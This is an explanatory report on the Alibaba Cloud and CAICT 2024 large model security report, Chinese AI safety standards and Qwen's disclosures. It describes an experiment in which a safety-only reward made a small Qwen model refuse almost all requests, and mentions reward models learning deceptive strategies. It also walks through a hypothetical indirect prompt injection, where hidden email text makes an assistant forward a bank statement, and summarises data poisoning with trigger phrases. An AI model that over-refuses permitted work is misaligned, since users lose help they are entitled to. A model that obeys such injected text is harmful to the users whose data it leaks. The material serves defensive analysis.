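# Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's Large Model Security Research Report (2024)

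## What the report is and how it classifies risks

Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* (2024) is a Chinese industry report on the risks of large AI models, measures against those risks, and uses of the models in security work. Its Chinese title, 《大模型安全研究报告（2024年）》, can equally be translated as *Large Model Security Research Report (2024)*. A large model, or foundation model, is a neural network that developers train on broad data and use for many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Alibaba Cloud is the cloud-computing company of the Alibaba group, which develops the Qwen models. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

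Work on the report began in February 2024 and went through seven stages: preliminary research, formal launch, agreement on a framework, drafting, consultation, expert review and revision. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's security research institute wrote the core chapters and edited the full report. Another 31 organisations contributed, most of them technology and security companies. The publication date, 23 September 2024, comes from issue 17 of *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows the field. Searches found no launch event and no copy on the publishers' websites. The full text is on the document server of a Chinese financial-information site.

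The Large Model Security Research Report (2024) is voluntary guidance, and its preface describes it as a useful reference for all sides. It is not a law or a safety policy for Qwen.

The English titles vary between "safety" and "security" because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* defines AI safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences, such as accidents and misuse, and AI security as the defence of the AI system itself against attack. Official translations vary too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) points out that the English text of a major Communist Party decision of July 2024 uses AI "safety" where translations of some earlier documents used "security". The Alibaba Cloud and CAICT report covers both senses in the same classification, which includes chatbots inventing facts as well as vulnerabilities in the underlying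 software.

The report divides its subject into two halves. One, "large models' own *anquan*", covers the risks of the models and the protection of systems built on them. The other surveys how models can help with network defence, data protection and content moderation. The risk classification belongs to the half on the models themselves.

### The risk map

The Large Model Security Research Report (2024) calls its classification a risk map. The map covers foundation models that handle language, or language together with images and sound. It leaves out the versions that companies adapt for banking, medicine or transport, although the report notes that the safety of such a version depends heavily on its foundation model.

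The *Large Model Security Research Report (2024)* takes as its starting point ISO/IEC 5338, the international standard on the life-cycle processes of AI systems. However, its map sorts risks by four parts of the system rather than by life-cycle stages such as design, testing, deployment, operation and retirement. *Training data* is the material from which the model learns, and the *algorithm model* is the trained network. The *system platform* comprises the software frameworks, tools and plugins around the network, and the *business application* is the service that users meet. Companies build the parts in roughly this order, but the parts overlap in time, since a platform is in use from the first day of development to the last day of service. Testing, which would be a separate stage in a life cycle, has no category of its own.

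Within each part, the report separates key risks, which have a high probability and a large impact, from general risks, which it defines as the reverse. It describes 16 key risks.

| Part of the system | Key risk | What the authors mean by it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Illicit acquisition | Getting data by improper means or without authorisation |
| | Illegal or harmful content | Unlawful material, trade secrets or private information in the data |
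| | Poisoning | An attacker plants malicious samples or alters the data |
| | Low quality | Errors and noise that weaken the training |
| | Lack of diversity | Data too uniform to cover the situations the model will meet |
| Algorithm model | Insufficient robustness | Failure on rare, unfamiliar inputs or on inputs crafted to mislead |
| | Hallucination | Plausible answers with inaccurate or invented content |
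| | Bias and discrimination | Leanings that lead to unfair judgements or discriminatory output |
| | Poor interpretability | Nobody can explain in detail how an input led to an output |
| System platform | Machine-learning frameworks | Holes in base software such as TensorFlow or Torch |
| | Development toolchain | Holes in application-building tools such as LangChain, through which attackers can run code or database commands |
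| | System logic flaws | Faults in permissions, data isolation, access control or business rules |
| | Plugins | Faults in add-ons that connect the model to other services: leaks, prompt injection, forged requests between plugins |
| Business application | Illegal or harmful output | Content that threatens national security, public safety, ethics or industry rules |
| | Data leakage | Attackers extract training data, or users carelessly give away their own secrets |
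| | Malicious use | Users who turn the model to illegal or unethical ends |

The *Large Model Security Research Report* counts hallucination, prompt injection and plugin flaws as risks that arrived with large models. Data leakage, bias and system flaws are older AI problems that large models make worse. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. It has no row of its own in the map, which is odd for a risk the report lists as new. The report mentions it under plugins and data leakage, and the "carefully designed prompts" in its account of robustness seem to be much the same thing.

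The report's text gives one example of a general risk in each part: leakage of training data, insufficient testing of the model, unauthorised access to or use of the platform, and out-of-date test data in the application. Two of these overlap with key risks. Leakage of training data is a general risk under "training data", but theft of training data through the live service is a key risk under "business application". Unauthorised access to the platform is a general risk, but the logic flaws that let unauthorised people in are a key risk. The ratings make sense if they apply to the route rather than the resulting harm, since copying a dataset off a company's server is a different route from extracting the same data through a chatbot. But the report never explains this, so a reader who checks the map to see how serious a leak of training data is will find two different ratings.

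### Goals, attributes and protected objects

The map feeds a framework with four layers, which the authors arrange from the top down: goals, attributes, protected objects and safeguards.

Each part of the map has its own goal. Training data should be "secure and trustworthy", meaning that nobody steals it or tampers with it, it doesn't expose users' private information, and it reflects the world as it is. The algorithm model should be "secure and reliable", behaving as expected within its specified operating conditions and staying under control throughout. The system platform should be "secure and stable", so developers should find and repair vulnerabilities and monitor the traffic between model and plugins. The business application should be "secure and controllable", which mainly requires that its purpose comply with the law and social ethics.

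The level below the goals consists of 13 attributes, which the report bases on two terminology standards, the international ISO/IEC 22989 and the Chinese GB/T 41867. The attributes are authenticity, diversity, accuracy, confidentiality, accountability, predictability, fairness, transparency, explainability, compliance, reliability, controllability and robustness. Some match a key risk almost by name. Diversity addresses the lack of diversity in training data, fairness addresses bias, and explainability addresses poor interpretability.

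Other attributes cover less than their names suggest, and anyone who applies the framework should read the definitions before using the labels:

- *Authenticity* concerns the training data alone, which should reflect how the world and society really work.
- *Accuracy* is the model's correct fulfilment of the security requirements that someone has set for it. It does not mean that the answers are true. Hallucination, one of the 16 key risks, therefore has no attribute directly opposite it. The nearest is reliability, which the authors define as consistent, expected behaviour and results.
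- *Confidentiality* protects information about the model's parameters, architecture and training process. Users' messages are not in the definition.
- *Robustness* means keeping up performance "under any circumstances". No system does that, so a company that wants to test for robustness has to choose its own threshold.

The protected objects are system, data, user and behaviour. "System" includes the model, its software, servers and sensors. "Data" covers training data, test data and what users type in while the service runs. A "user" can be a person, a company, an account, a program or a device with its own identity. "Behaviour" is the interaction between users and the system, including calls between the model's system and other systems. These objects apply across the four parts of the map.

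The layers correspond well for a simple risk such as poisoning, which occurs in the training data, violates the goal of trustworthy data, damages authenticity, and has data as its object. They correspond less neatly for attacks on a working product.

### One attack under several headings

Suppose a company sells an email assistant that uses a large model to read and write text and a plugin to fetch, send and delete messages. A user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction in white text on a white background to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address and then delete the stranger's message. The plugin passes the whole message to the model. The model can't reliably distinguish the user's request from text in the mail, so it follows the hidden instruction, and the plugin sends the statement.

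Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the model directly. The report considers this kind of attack, and uses deleting emails as its example of a plugin action that should need the user's approval.

The attack belongs under at least three headings on the report's risk map. The model failed to recognise an input designed to mislead it, which is insufficient robustness. The plugin passed on the injected text and leaked sensitive information, both of which the report lists under plugin risks. If the assistant had permission to send attachments to strangers without asking, its access control was also flawed, which counts as a system logic flaw.

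Two further headings, data leakage and malicious use, fit the attack poorly, although both seem to apply. The report describes only two kinds of data leakage: attackers extracting training data, and users carelessly giving away their own information. Neither covers a third party stealing a user's private mail, such as the bank statement, while the service is running. Malicious use is doubtful because the culprit never opened the assistant, and whether the sender of an email counts as a "user" depends on how broadly one reads the report's definition, which already includes accounts and programs. The attack affects all four protected objects.

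The categories are places to look for weaknesses rather than kinds of incident, and one incident will often fall into several of them. This is useful in a design review because each category points to different people who could have stopped the attack: the model's developers, the plugin's developer, or the engineers who set the permissions. The categories are poorly suited to keeping statistics. A company that logs every incident under a single category would file this one under "plugins" or "robustness" depending on who recorded it, so its yearly totals would mean little.

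Other classifications by system part divide the system differently. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) summarises a scheme by Tianyu Cui and colleagues, who divide a system into input, language model, toolchain and output and list 12 risks with 44 sub-topics. Their input module has a category for adversarial prompts, which would cover the stranger's hidden line, though the plugin's part in the attack would still belong to the toolchain. Their scheme has no separate module for training data, which accounts for almost a third of Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's key risks.

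### What the ratings leave out

Busy readers are most likely to use the map's division into key and general risks, but it is the part with the least support. The report gives no probabilities, severity scale or counts of past incidents, and it does not identify who rated the risks. The authors consulted suppliers and users of large models and had experts review the draft, so they may well have had material for such ratings, but they published none of it. Readers therefore cannot check why poor interpretability is a key risk and insufficient testing is not. The report also does not rank the 16 risks against each other. A company that wants priorities for its own product has to rate the risks itself.

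The rule also leaves unclear how to classify a risk that is unlikely but catastrophic. A key risk is both likely and severe, and a general risk is "the reverse". If "the reverse" means both unlikely and mild, such a risk fits neither category. If it means anything that is not a key risk, a rare disaster is in the same category as out-of-date test data.

Much of the international debate on AI safety is about *frontier risks*, which are severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or a system that escapes human control. The report's 16 key risks include neither help with weapons nor loss of control. "Malicious use" is broad enough to include help with weapons, but the report names no particular misuse under that heading. Only a few scattered passages in the report bear on frontier risks.

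The most technical of them is a single sentence on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training method, people rank a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings, and developers use its scores to train the first. The report warns that the reward model may learn deceptive strategies and so produce "deceptive" alignment, and it calls for more reliable methods. Researchers usually use "deceptive alignment" to mean that the model being trained behaves well because it is in training and would act differently later. The report places the deception in the reward model, which is closer to the familiar problem of a faulty scoring system. The sentence appears in a passage on reducing hallucination, and the report does not develop the point.

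Controllability is one of the 13 attributes. The report defines it in a single clause, roughly as the ability of humans or another outside agent to intervene in the model. It doesn't provide a test for controllability or explain how control might fail.

The Large Model Security Research Report (2024) discusses cyberattacks briefly. Its preface lists as one of the new risks that attacks are becoming easy enough for anyone to carry out. The report later mentions malware that models generate automatically, but as a reason to use large models in defence, and does not list it among the key risks.

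The Large Model Security Research Report (2024) gives its gravest warnings in the closing outlook. It says that models may severely disrupt the social order as they approach human ability. They may come to generate over 90% of the information on the internet, a figure the report gives without a source, which would make the truth hard to establish. Malfunctioning financial agents, robots and self-driving cars could endanger life and property. Systems in farming, the chemical industry and the nuclear industry could damage soil, sea and air if they malfunction or are attacked. This passage is about industrial pollution and does not discuss weapons.

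The report names neither chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse nor loss of control, though some summaries have been unclear about this. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI grouped the report with three CAICT reports from December and wrote that together they addressed both risks, which may be true of the group as a whole. An earlier Concordia AI newsletter was more accurate because it mentioned only controllability and the worries about robots and about the financial, chemical and nuclear industries.

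Earlier Chinese documents had covered the omitted risks. On 9 September 2024, two weeks before the report came out, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a framework that listed misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks and the possibility that AI becomes uncontrollable, though Concordia AI found few technical measures in it aimed at those dangers. CAICT itself had discussed humans losing control of AI systems in a November 2023 paper, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. The report most likely omits these risks because it aims to cover what it calls basic and common risks, and requiring high probability as well as high impact excludes most frontier risks.

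Two years later, the report's classification of risks looks dated where its coverage was thin. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a principle on preventing loss of control, an annex on grading risks, and another on managing the risks of AI agents such as the email assistant. Its preface also calls for vigilance about models that improve themselves, and about whether the speed and direction of that improvement will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

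## The safeguards it recommends, from training data to live service

Alibaba Cloud and CAICT recommend 16 groups of safeguards: five for training data, five for the model, two for the platform and four for the application. These don't correspond one-to-one with the 16 key risks. Most entries describe a technique in a paragraph or two. The report contains no experiments showing how well the techniques work, and it seldom mentions how they might fail.

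### Training data

A company can collect data from the web or from users, buy or exchange it, or use data from its own business. For web data, the report recommends that crawlers collect only open material and not break through technical barriers. The company should keep a list of bad sources and record where and when it collected everything. It should tell users the purpose, use and storage period of their data before they consent. Bought data needs a contract, but a contract only shows that the seller made a promise. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) go further and forbid using bought data unless the seller can vouch for its source, quality and security with documents.

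For labelling training examples, the report recommends separate roles for annotators, reviewers, arbitrators and supervisors. Annotators should pass an exam before they start, and the company should control and log access to the data. Reviewers then check all or a sample of the labels, which catches careless work but not a bad labelling rule that everyone applies correctly.

The finished dataset goes through checks for illegal content, privacy, poisoning and diversity. The check for illegal content follows a Chinese regulation on online information that lists 11 illegal and 9 undesirable categories. Keyword matching and classifiers handle text; image and speech recognition handle media; and sandboxes (isolated test environments) handle code. Keyword lists miss euphemisms and also remove news reports and medical texts that contain the listed words. The report concedes a similar weakness in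 its privacy check, where pattern searches for data such as phone numbers produce both misses and false alarms, and suggests also looking at the context.

A company can check for poisoning by comparing the content, features and labels of suspect and normal data, which requires only the data. It can also compare how the model trains on them and how its neurons respond, but this requires access to the model's internals and help from its developers. A company that builds on someone else's model can therefore usually compare only the data. Poisoned documents can also make up a very small share of the training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when they encounter a trigger phrase.

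The report names several statistics for diversity, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all categories, where *p* is a category's actual share and *q* is its target share, and it is zero when the two distributions match exactly. The figures below are an illustration, not taken from the report, for a company that draws its text from three sources.

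| Source | Target share | Share now | Contribution | Share after rebalancing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sites | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.392 | 0.5 | 0.112 |
| Books | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.081 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Forums | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.110 | 0.2 | −0.081 |
| **KL divergence** | | | **0.20 nats** | | **0.03 nats** |

At 0.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), the new mix is clearly closer to the target, but the report sets no pass mark, so the company has to decide whether that is close enough. The report also doesn't explain how to choose the target or which distribution goes first in the formula. The order matters, since swapping the two changes the original 0.20 to 0.23. The measure only compares the shares of each category, so the score stays the same even if the forums merely repeat the news sites.

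A company whose data are too uniform can alter existing examples, for instance by rotating images or adding noise to recordings, or generate new ones. The report advises mixing synthetic and real data "in a certain proportion" but doesn't give the proportion. Synthetic examples can pass on the mistakes of the model that wrote them, and can enlarge a dataset without making it more varied. The report's remark that synthetic data makes up little of pre-training soon became outdated. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, got about 40% of its pre-training mix from synthetic data.

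The last group for training data covers alignment datasets, which developers use to bring a model's answers into line with human values. The report describes three kinds:

- *Positive samples* are good answers that people have written or labelled. Developers fine-tune on them and use ratings of helpfulness, harmlessness and factual basis to guide the reward model. The result reflects whatever those people's values happen to be.
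- *Malicious samples* are labelled attack prompts and harmful texts. The report wants them both for testing a model and for making it more robust. A team that uses the same samples for both will get flattering scores, so it should keep some back for testing.
- *Retrieval data* are laws, regulations and company rules that the model looks up when it answers. They are easy to update, but they help only if the search finds the right rule.

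### The model

The report recommends testing models for robustness, hallucination and bias, and it names datasets for each.

| Property | Datasets named | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar input | Flipkart, DDXPlus | Shopping reviews; simulated patients to diagnose |
| Robustness to misleading input | AdvGLUE, ANLI, PromptBench | Language tasks that people or programs have made deliberately tricky |
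| Hallucination | TruthfulQA, HalluQA, UHGEval | Questions that invite common falsehoods; Chinese news texts to continue |
| Bias | WINOGENDER, BOLD | Sentences about pronouns and occupations; openings of texts about social groups |

This list needs replacing more than anything else in the report. The datasets are public and mostly several years old, so their questions have had time to get into training data, and a high score may only show that a model has seen the answers. This is a particular problem for Flipkart and DDXPlus, which can test a model on unfamiliar input only if it hasn't trained on them. None of the tests gives the model tools to use, so none would reveal that an email assistant forwards bank statements to strangers. AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in June 2024, does test whether hidden instructions can make an agent do this kind of thing. The report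 warns that tests for models that handle images and sound are at an early stage.

For robustness, the report mainly recommends adversarial training. Developers build examples with misleading characters, words, sentences or meanings and train the model to respond to them correctly, which helps against the attacks they anticipated.

A company that can't retrain its model can still change the prompt. In the email assistant, the developer could add a line telling the model to ignore any instruction outside the original task. The developer could also put the user's request after the email instead of before it, or place special symbols around the email to mark it as data. The report gives "ignore the instructions below" as an example of an attack that reordering defeats, which seems to be a mistake, because that wording would target the request once it was moved to the end. These measures are easy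 to apply, but they are unreliable. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The defences they broke included marking off untrusted text and repeating the request after it.

The report recommends retrieval, fine-tuning, chain of thought and value alignment as safeguards against hallucination. With retrieval, the model looks up outside sources. It can search once before answering, which suits a simple factual question, or repeatedly while it works through a complicated one. It can also draft an answer first, then search and correct it. If the search returns a wrong or outdated page, the model may repeat the error and appear more authoritative than it would without retrieval. Retrieval also makes prompt injection easier, because it puts other people's text into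 the prompt.

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on selected examples. If a model contradicts what it said earlier in a conversation, the report suggests fine-tuning it on long conversations with correct replies. The improvement may not carry over to conversations unlike the examples.

The report describes *chain of thought* as showing the model a few worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning. This technique is now largely outdated. Eleven days before the report came out, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length without such examples, and other developers followed. The report also says chain of thought makes reasoning more transparent, which is only partly true. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint about 25% of the time.

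*Value alignment* means reinforcement learning from human feedback or from a mix of human and AI feedback. The report points out that human feedback depends on good, up-to-date ratings. AI feedback is cheaper and is now a common part of training, though the 2024 report describes it as early-stage research. However, an AI rater can pass its own errors to the model, and both human and AI raters may reward an answer because it sounds convincing.

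The choice of method for reducing bias again depends on access. Developers can train on examples of bias, change the loss function (the score that training is meant to reduce), freeze some parameters or remove neurons linked to discrimination. Without further training, they can adjust the model's weights or the keywords in the input. Removing neurons may damage unrelated abilities, and any of these methods may reduce bias only for the groups for which bias was measured.

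The report's advice on interpretability is closer to a survey of research. Local methods, such as SHAP and LIME, estimate which parts of an input affected one answer. Global methods look for the features a model represents internally, and the report mentions Anthropic's attempts to break neurons down into single features. These methods can help researchers find faults, but they don't yet fully explain a decision, such as why a bank's model turned down a loan. A plausible explanation from SHAP or attention weights can also be wrong.

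### The platform

Most of the report's advice on hardening the platform is ordinary software security. It recommends that developers follow secure coding rules, test the system in several ways, including simulated attacks, check regularly for vulnerabilities and rehearse their response to incidents. For the supply chain, it recommends knowing which open-source components are in use, following updates and choosing reputable suppliers. Scanning components finds vulnerabilities that someone has already reported. Access control means verifying every user, granting permissions by level and limiting the rate of requests, but it doesn't stop an attack that arrives in a legitimate user's email.

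The plugin safeguards do address that attack. Besides checks on inputs and suppliers, the report recommends *least privilege*, which means giving a plugin only the functions, data and permissions it needs. An assistant that just summarises mail needs permission only to read it. The stranger's hidden instruction may still fool the model, but the plugin can't send the bank statement. This is probably the most valuable safeguard in the report because it works even when the model fails, though it makes the assistant less useful.

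If the assistant has to send or delete mail, the report recommends human approval for privileged operations. People get used to clicking "approve", and an approval screen is of little use if it shows the model's own description of the action instead of the actual recipient and attachment. The report leaves the company to decide which operations besides deletion count as privileged.

### One request through the live service

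Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that a child has swallowed paracetamol tablets and asks how many are dangerous. An input check that uses a keyword library and a classifier to detect illegal or harmful content may misclassify this as a question about self-harm and block it.

For sensitive topics that a service can't avoid, the report proposes a safe reply. Staff can write a fixed answer, which is predictable, but a standard text about suicide wouldn't help this parent. The company can instead fine-tune a separate model to give safe replies. That model can respond to the actual question but may answer it incorrectly.

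If the request passes the input check, the main model answers and a second check examines the output. When that check finds a problem, the service can end the conversation or rewrite the answer. Rewriting is better for the user, though it might remove the figure the parent needed. If the chatbot displays its answer word by word, the user may see part of a harmful reply before the check finishes. Attackers can also disguise a request or spread it over several messages.

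The report recommends labelling the content a service generates. Visible labels include a notice on the page, a line at the start and end of a text, a logo in the corner of an image, or a spoken announcement. Hidden watermarks change images, video or sound in ways that software can detect but people don't notice. The provider can also write its name and the time into the file's header. Someone can crop out a logo or strip a header, and heavy editing can damage a watermark. The report lists no hidden watermark for text. Google DeepMind published one, SynthID-Text, a month after the report came out, though thorough paraphrasing weakens it.

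Chinese rules on labelling have become stricter since then. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible labels and hidden labels in file metadata, and encourage watermarks. In its account of the first year, the video platform Douyin (2026) described urging creators to declare AI content themselves, which does little about people who want to deceive. The law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026) records that internet regulators acted in February 2026 against false information without AI labels. In September 2026 the broadcasting regulator announced that programmes made with AI must carry labels and that people must review key production stages and the finished programme (Li, 2026, *Broadcast Programmes Using AI Must Carry Content Labels*).

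Account controls are meant to prevent abuse of the service and account takeovers. The report suggests identifying devices, limiting how often an account can call the service, asking for a second proof of identity and watching for logins from unusual places. It also suggests analysing typing rhythm, faces and voices, which gives the company more sensitive data to protect. Puzzles designed to tell humans from bots have lost much of their value as models have learned to solve them. The last group of safeguards, user terms and privacy policies, sets out what users may do and what happens to their data. These documents give a company grounds for closing an account, but a determined abuser will ignore them.

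### The numbers that TC260 supplies

Alibaba Cloud had helped to write much more precise rules seven months earlier. It was one of the organisations that drafted the February 2024 requirements of TC260, which define 31 risks in training data and answers. Eight concern "socialist core values", nine discrimination, and the rest commercial violations, other people's rights and services with special safety needs. The requirements set sample sizes and pass marks:

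| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, with keywords, classifiers or similar tools | 10% of the data | 98% |
| The model's answers, by hand, by keyword and by classifier | 1,000 questions for each method | 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

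A provider must also reject any data source with more than 5% illegal or undesirable content. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system and history, so it can't pass by refusing all political questions.

The pass marks make results comparable, but they are fairly loose. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, and all unacceptable answers count equally, however serious they are. The provider may also write the questions and run the tests itself. Checking a sample of the data by hand can easily miss poisoning. If one item in 10,000 is poisoned, a sample of 4,000 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. Under the requirements, providers must also watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself, or is used to make malware or biological or chemical weapons, but the list of 31 risks doesn't mention these dangers.

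These tests are part of China's registration of public AI services. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the requirements are the standard for the security assessment under Article 17 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people applies through its local internet regulator and submits the assessment report. Under TC260's text, a failed item doesn't automatically end the process. The provider explains the failure, and the report's conclusion is that the service "partially" meets the requirements. The text doesn't specify what the regulator does next.

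Companies that build an application directly on a model already on file complete a simpler local registration. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 applications had completed the local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services* (2026). An application must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

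The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded the TC260 document on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud again helped to draft it. The standard keeps the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for answers in its main text, but the other pass marks in the table are now in an appendix "for reference". Test questions should cover every language and type of content the service supports. Providers must also regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. The 2024 document did not specifically require these inspections.

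Two companion standards took effect on the same day, the *Security Specification for Generative AI Pre-training and Fine-tuning Data* (2025) and the *Generative AI Data Annotation Security Specification* (2025). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the main standard, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts, given fierce competition and how quickly companies there replace their models.

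## What the report does and does not show about Qwen

The Large Model Security Research Report mentions Qwen twice, both times in its short history of large models. It lists Tongyi Qianwen, the Chinese name of the Qwen family, with Claude and LLaMA among language models from 2022 and 2023, and Qwen-VL Max, which handles images as well as text, among models from 2024. It contains no test results for either, no safeguard described as running on Qwen, and no promise on Alibaba's behalf. It does name products elsewhere. The half on security uses, for example, mentions that CAICT has launched a model called Zhiyu to answer developers' questions about personal-data rules.

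The report shows which practices Alibaba Cloud, which co-wrote it, recommends. It does not show whether Alibaba says it applies those practices to Qwen, or whether people outside Alibaba have evidence that it does. Evidence on those two points has to come from other documents, and most of those discussed here concern Qwen3, the 2025 generation.

### Training data and disclosure

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) is Alibaba's main account of how it built these models. The team pre-trained them on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 119 languages and dialects. It lists the material only by broad type, such as code, books, science and synthetic data. One Qwen model extracted some of the text from PDF-like documents, and another cleaned it up.

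The Qwen team also labelled over 30 trillion tokens for educational value, subject and safety, to help it filter the training data and choose the mix. So Alibaba says it screens Qwen's training data for safety and manages its diversity, as the 2024 report advises. It doesn't say what counted as unsafe or how much data it removed, so outsiders can't compare the filter with the report's list of illegal and undesirable content.

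Alibaba itself was soon using synthetic data on a large scale. In May 2025 the Qwen Team reported that earlier Qwen models had generated trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), an outside assessment published in December 2025, scored 13 companies' disclosure on 100 yes-or-no items. Alibaba scored 26, compared with an average of about 41 and a top score of 95 for IBM. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three influential developers of open models, averaged 30.

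The item-by-item scores are in the *Alibaba Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Alibaba got zero for its data acquisition methods, its public datasets and its web crawling. To earn the crawling point, it had to give the crawler's name and a way for site owners to opt out. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Qwen's crawlers keep to open material, as the 2024 report recommends. Alibaba tells users in Qwen Chat's privacy policy that it may use "de-identified" content to improve its models, but it doesn't say which other products supply user data. Alibaba published the overlap between training data and test questions for Qwen2 but not for Qwen3, which makes Qwen3's benchmark scores harder to trust.

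The score of 26 measures disclosure, and only roughly. A company can earn the point for risk thresholds by stating that it has none, so a zero on that item means that the scorers found no statement either way. Some points are easy to earn. Alibaba got one for enforcing its usage policy because its terms say that it "may use automated detection and monitoring mechanisms", and another for joining a Chinese set of safety commitments. Alibaba didn't submit its own entry, so the index team compiled one from public documents. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own entries score considerably higher, so Alibaba would probably have scored higher if it had taken part.

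### Testing and training the model

Stanford CRFM gave zero to all 12 items on risks, mitigations and release. It found no list of the risks Alibaba considered for Qwen3, no risk tests published with the model, no outside testers and no threshold that would delay a release. Hallucination is a partial exception, because Alibaba says it rewarded Qwen3 for accurate answers in retrieval tasks and tested one version on questions with false premises. The test doesn't seem to be public.

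The most useful figures on how a Qwen model responds to attack come from Alibaba itself and concern a small model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces Qwen3Guard, a set of filter models that classify text by safety. In one experiment, the team used a filter's classifications to train Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters compared with the flagship's 235 billion.

The team tried two reward rules. Under the simpler one, a response earned 1 if the filter judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The model learned to refuse almost everything. The hybrid rule added a second model that gave each answer a helpfulness score, *s*:

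- an unsafe response earned the lower of −10 and *s*;
- a refusal earned the lower of −5 and *s*;
- any other response earned *s*.

So refusing was usually better than doing harm but worse than giving a safe, useful answer. The test used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of attack prompts. A large Qwen model and WildGuard, a filter from outside Alibaba, judged the responses. GPQA is a test of scientific knowledge.

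| Qwen3-4B | Safe, by Qwen judge | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off, original | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 41.7 |
| Reasoning off, safety reward only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% | 42.0 |
| Reasoning off, hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 40.8 |
| Reasoning on, original | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 55.9 |
| Reasoning on, safety reward only | 99.7% | 100% | 95.2% | 53.1 |
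| Reasoning on, hybrid reward | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 51.2 |

Between 35% and 56% of the original model's responses were unsafe, depending on the judge and the mode. The hybrid reward clearly helped. In its summary, the Qwen Team cites WildGuard's figures, which show the share of safe responses rising from about 60% to over 97%. By the stricter Qwen judge's ratings, about one response in seven was still unsafe with reasoning off, and one in six with it on. The training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the model may do worse against unfamiliar attacks. The trained model also scored almost five points lower on GPQA with reasoning on.

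This is an example of the AI feedback that the 2024 report associated mainly with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The team kept Qwen3Guard out of the final judging because a model can learn to exploit flaws in its scorer. The experiment used only one small model, and it doesn't show that Alibaba trained its flagship this way.

### The platform

Model Studio is Alibaba Cloud's service for building applications on Qwen. Stanford CRFM gave it a point for its protections for business customers, including private network connections, encryption, data access controls, and separate development and live systems. These protections resemble the report's advice on hardening, but the evidence for them comes from Alibaba's own product pages.

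The scorers found no bug bounty covering Qwen3, no procedure for outsiders to report flaws in it, and no protocol for disclosing security incidents. Qwen Chat's terms forbid users from testing the service for vulnerabilities or "jailbreaking" it, and the scorers found no promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. Researchers who test the filters on the hosted service therefore take a legal risk.

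Qwen3 also supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Each company that connects Qwen to a tool still has to set the tool's permissions itself.

### Input and output checks

Qwen3Guard is also Alibaba's closest published match to the report's advice on checking a model's inputs and outputs. The filters have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, cover 119 languages and dialects, and are free to download. They label text as safe, unsafe or "controversial", meaning that some services would allow it and others wouldn't. To find controversial examples, the Qwen Team trained a strict and a lenient classifier on half of its data and ran both on the other half, then swapped the halves. It labeled an example controversial if the two classifiers disagreed. A company can run the filter in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose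 mode, which lets it through.

One version reads a complete prompt or reply. The other checks each token as the model writes it, so a service can stop a harmful reply before the user has seen all of it. To reduce false alarms, this second version raises a flag only after two suspicious tokens in a row. The team tested it on 813 replies in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence, and the first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. Reasoning text was harder, and in 569 samples that included it, the filter detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

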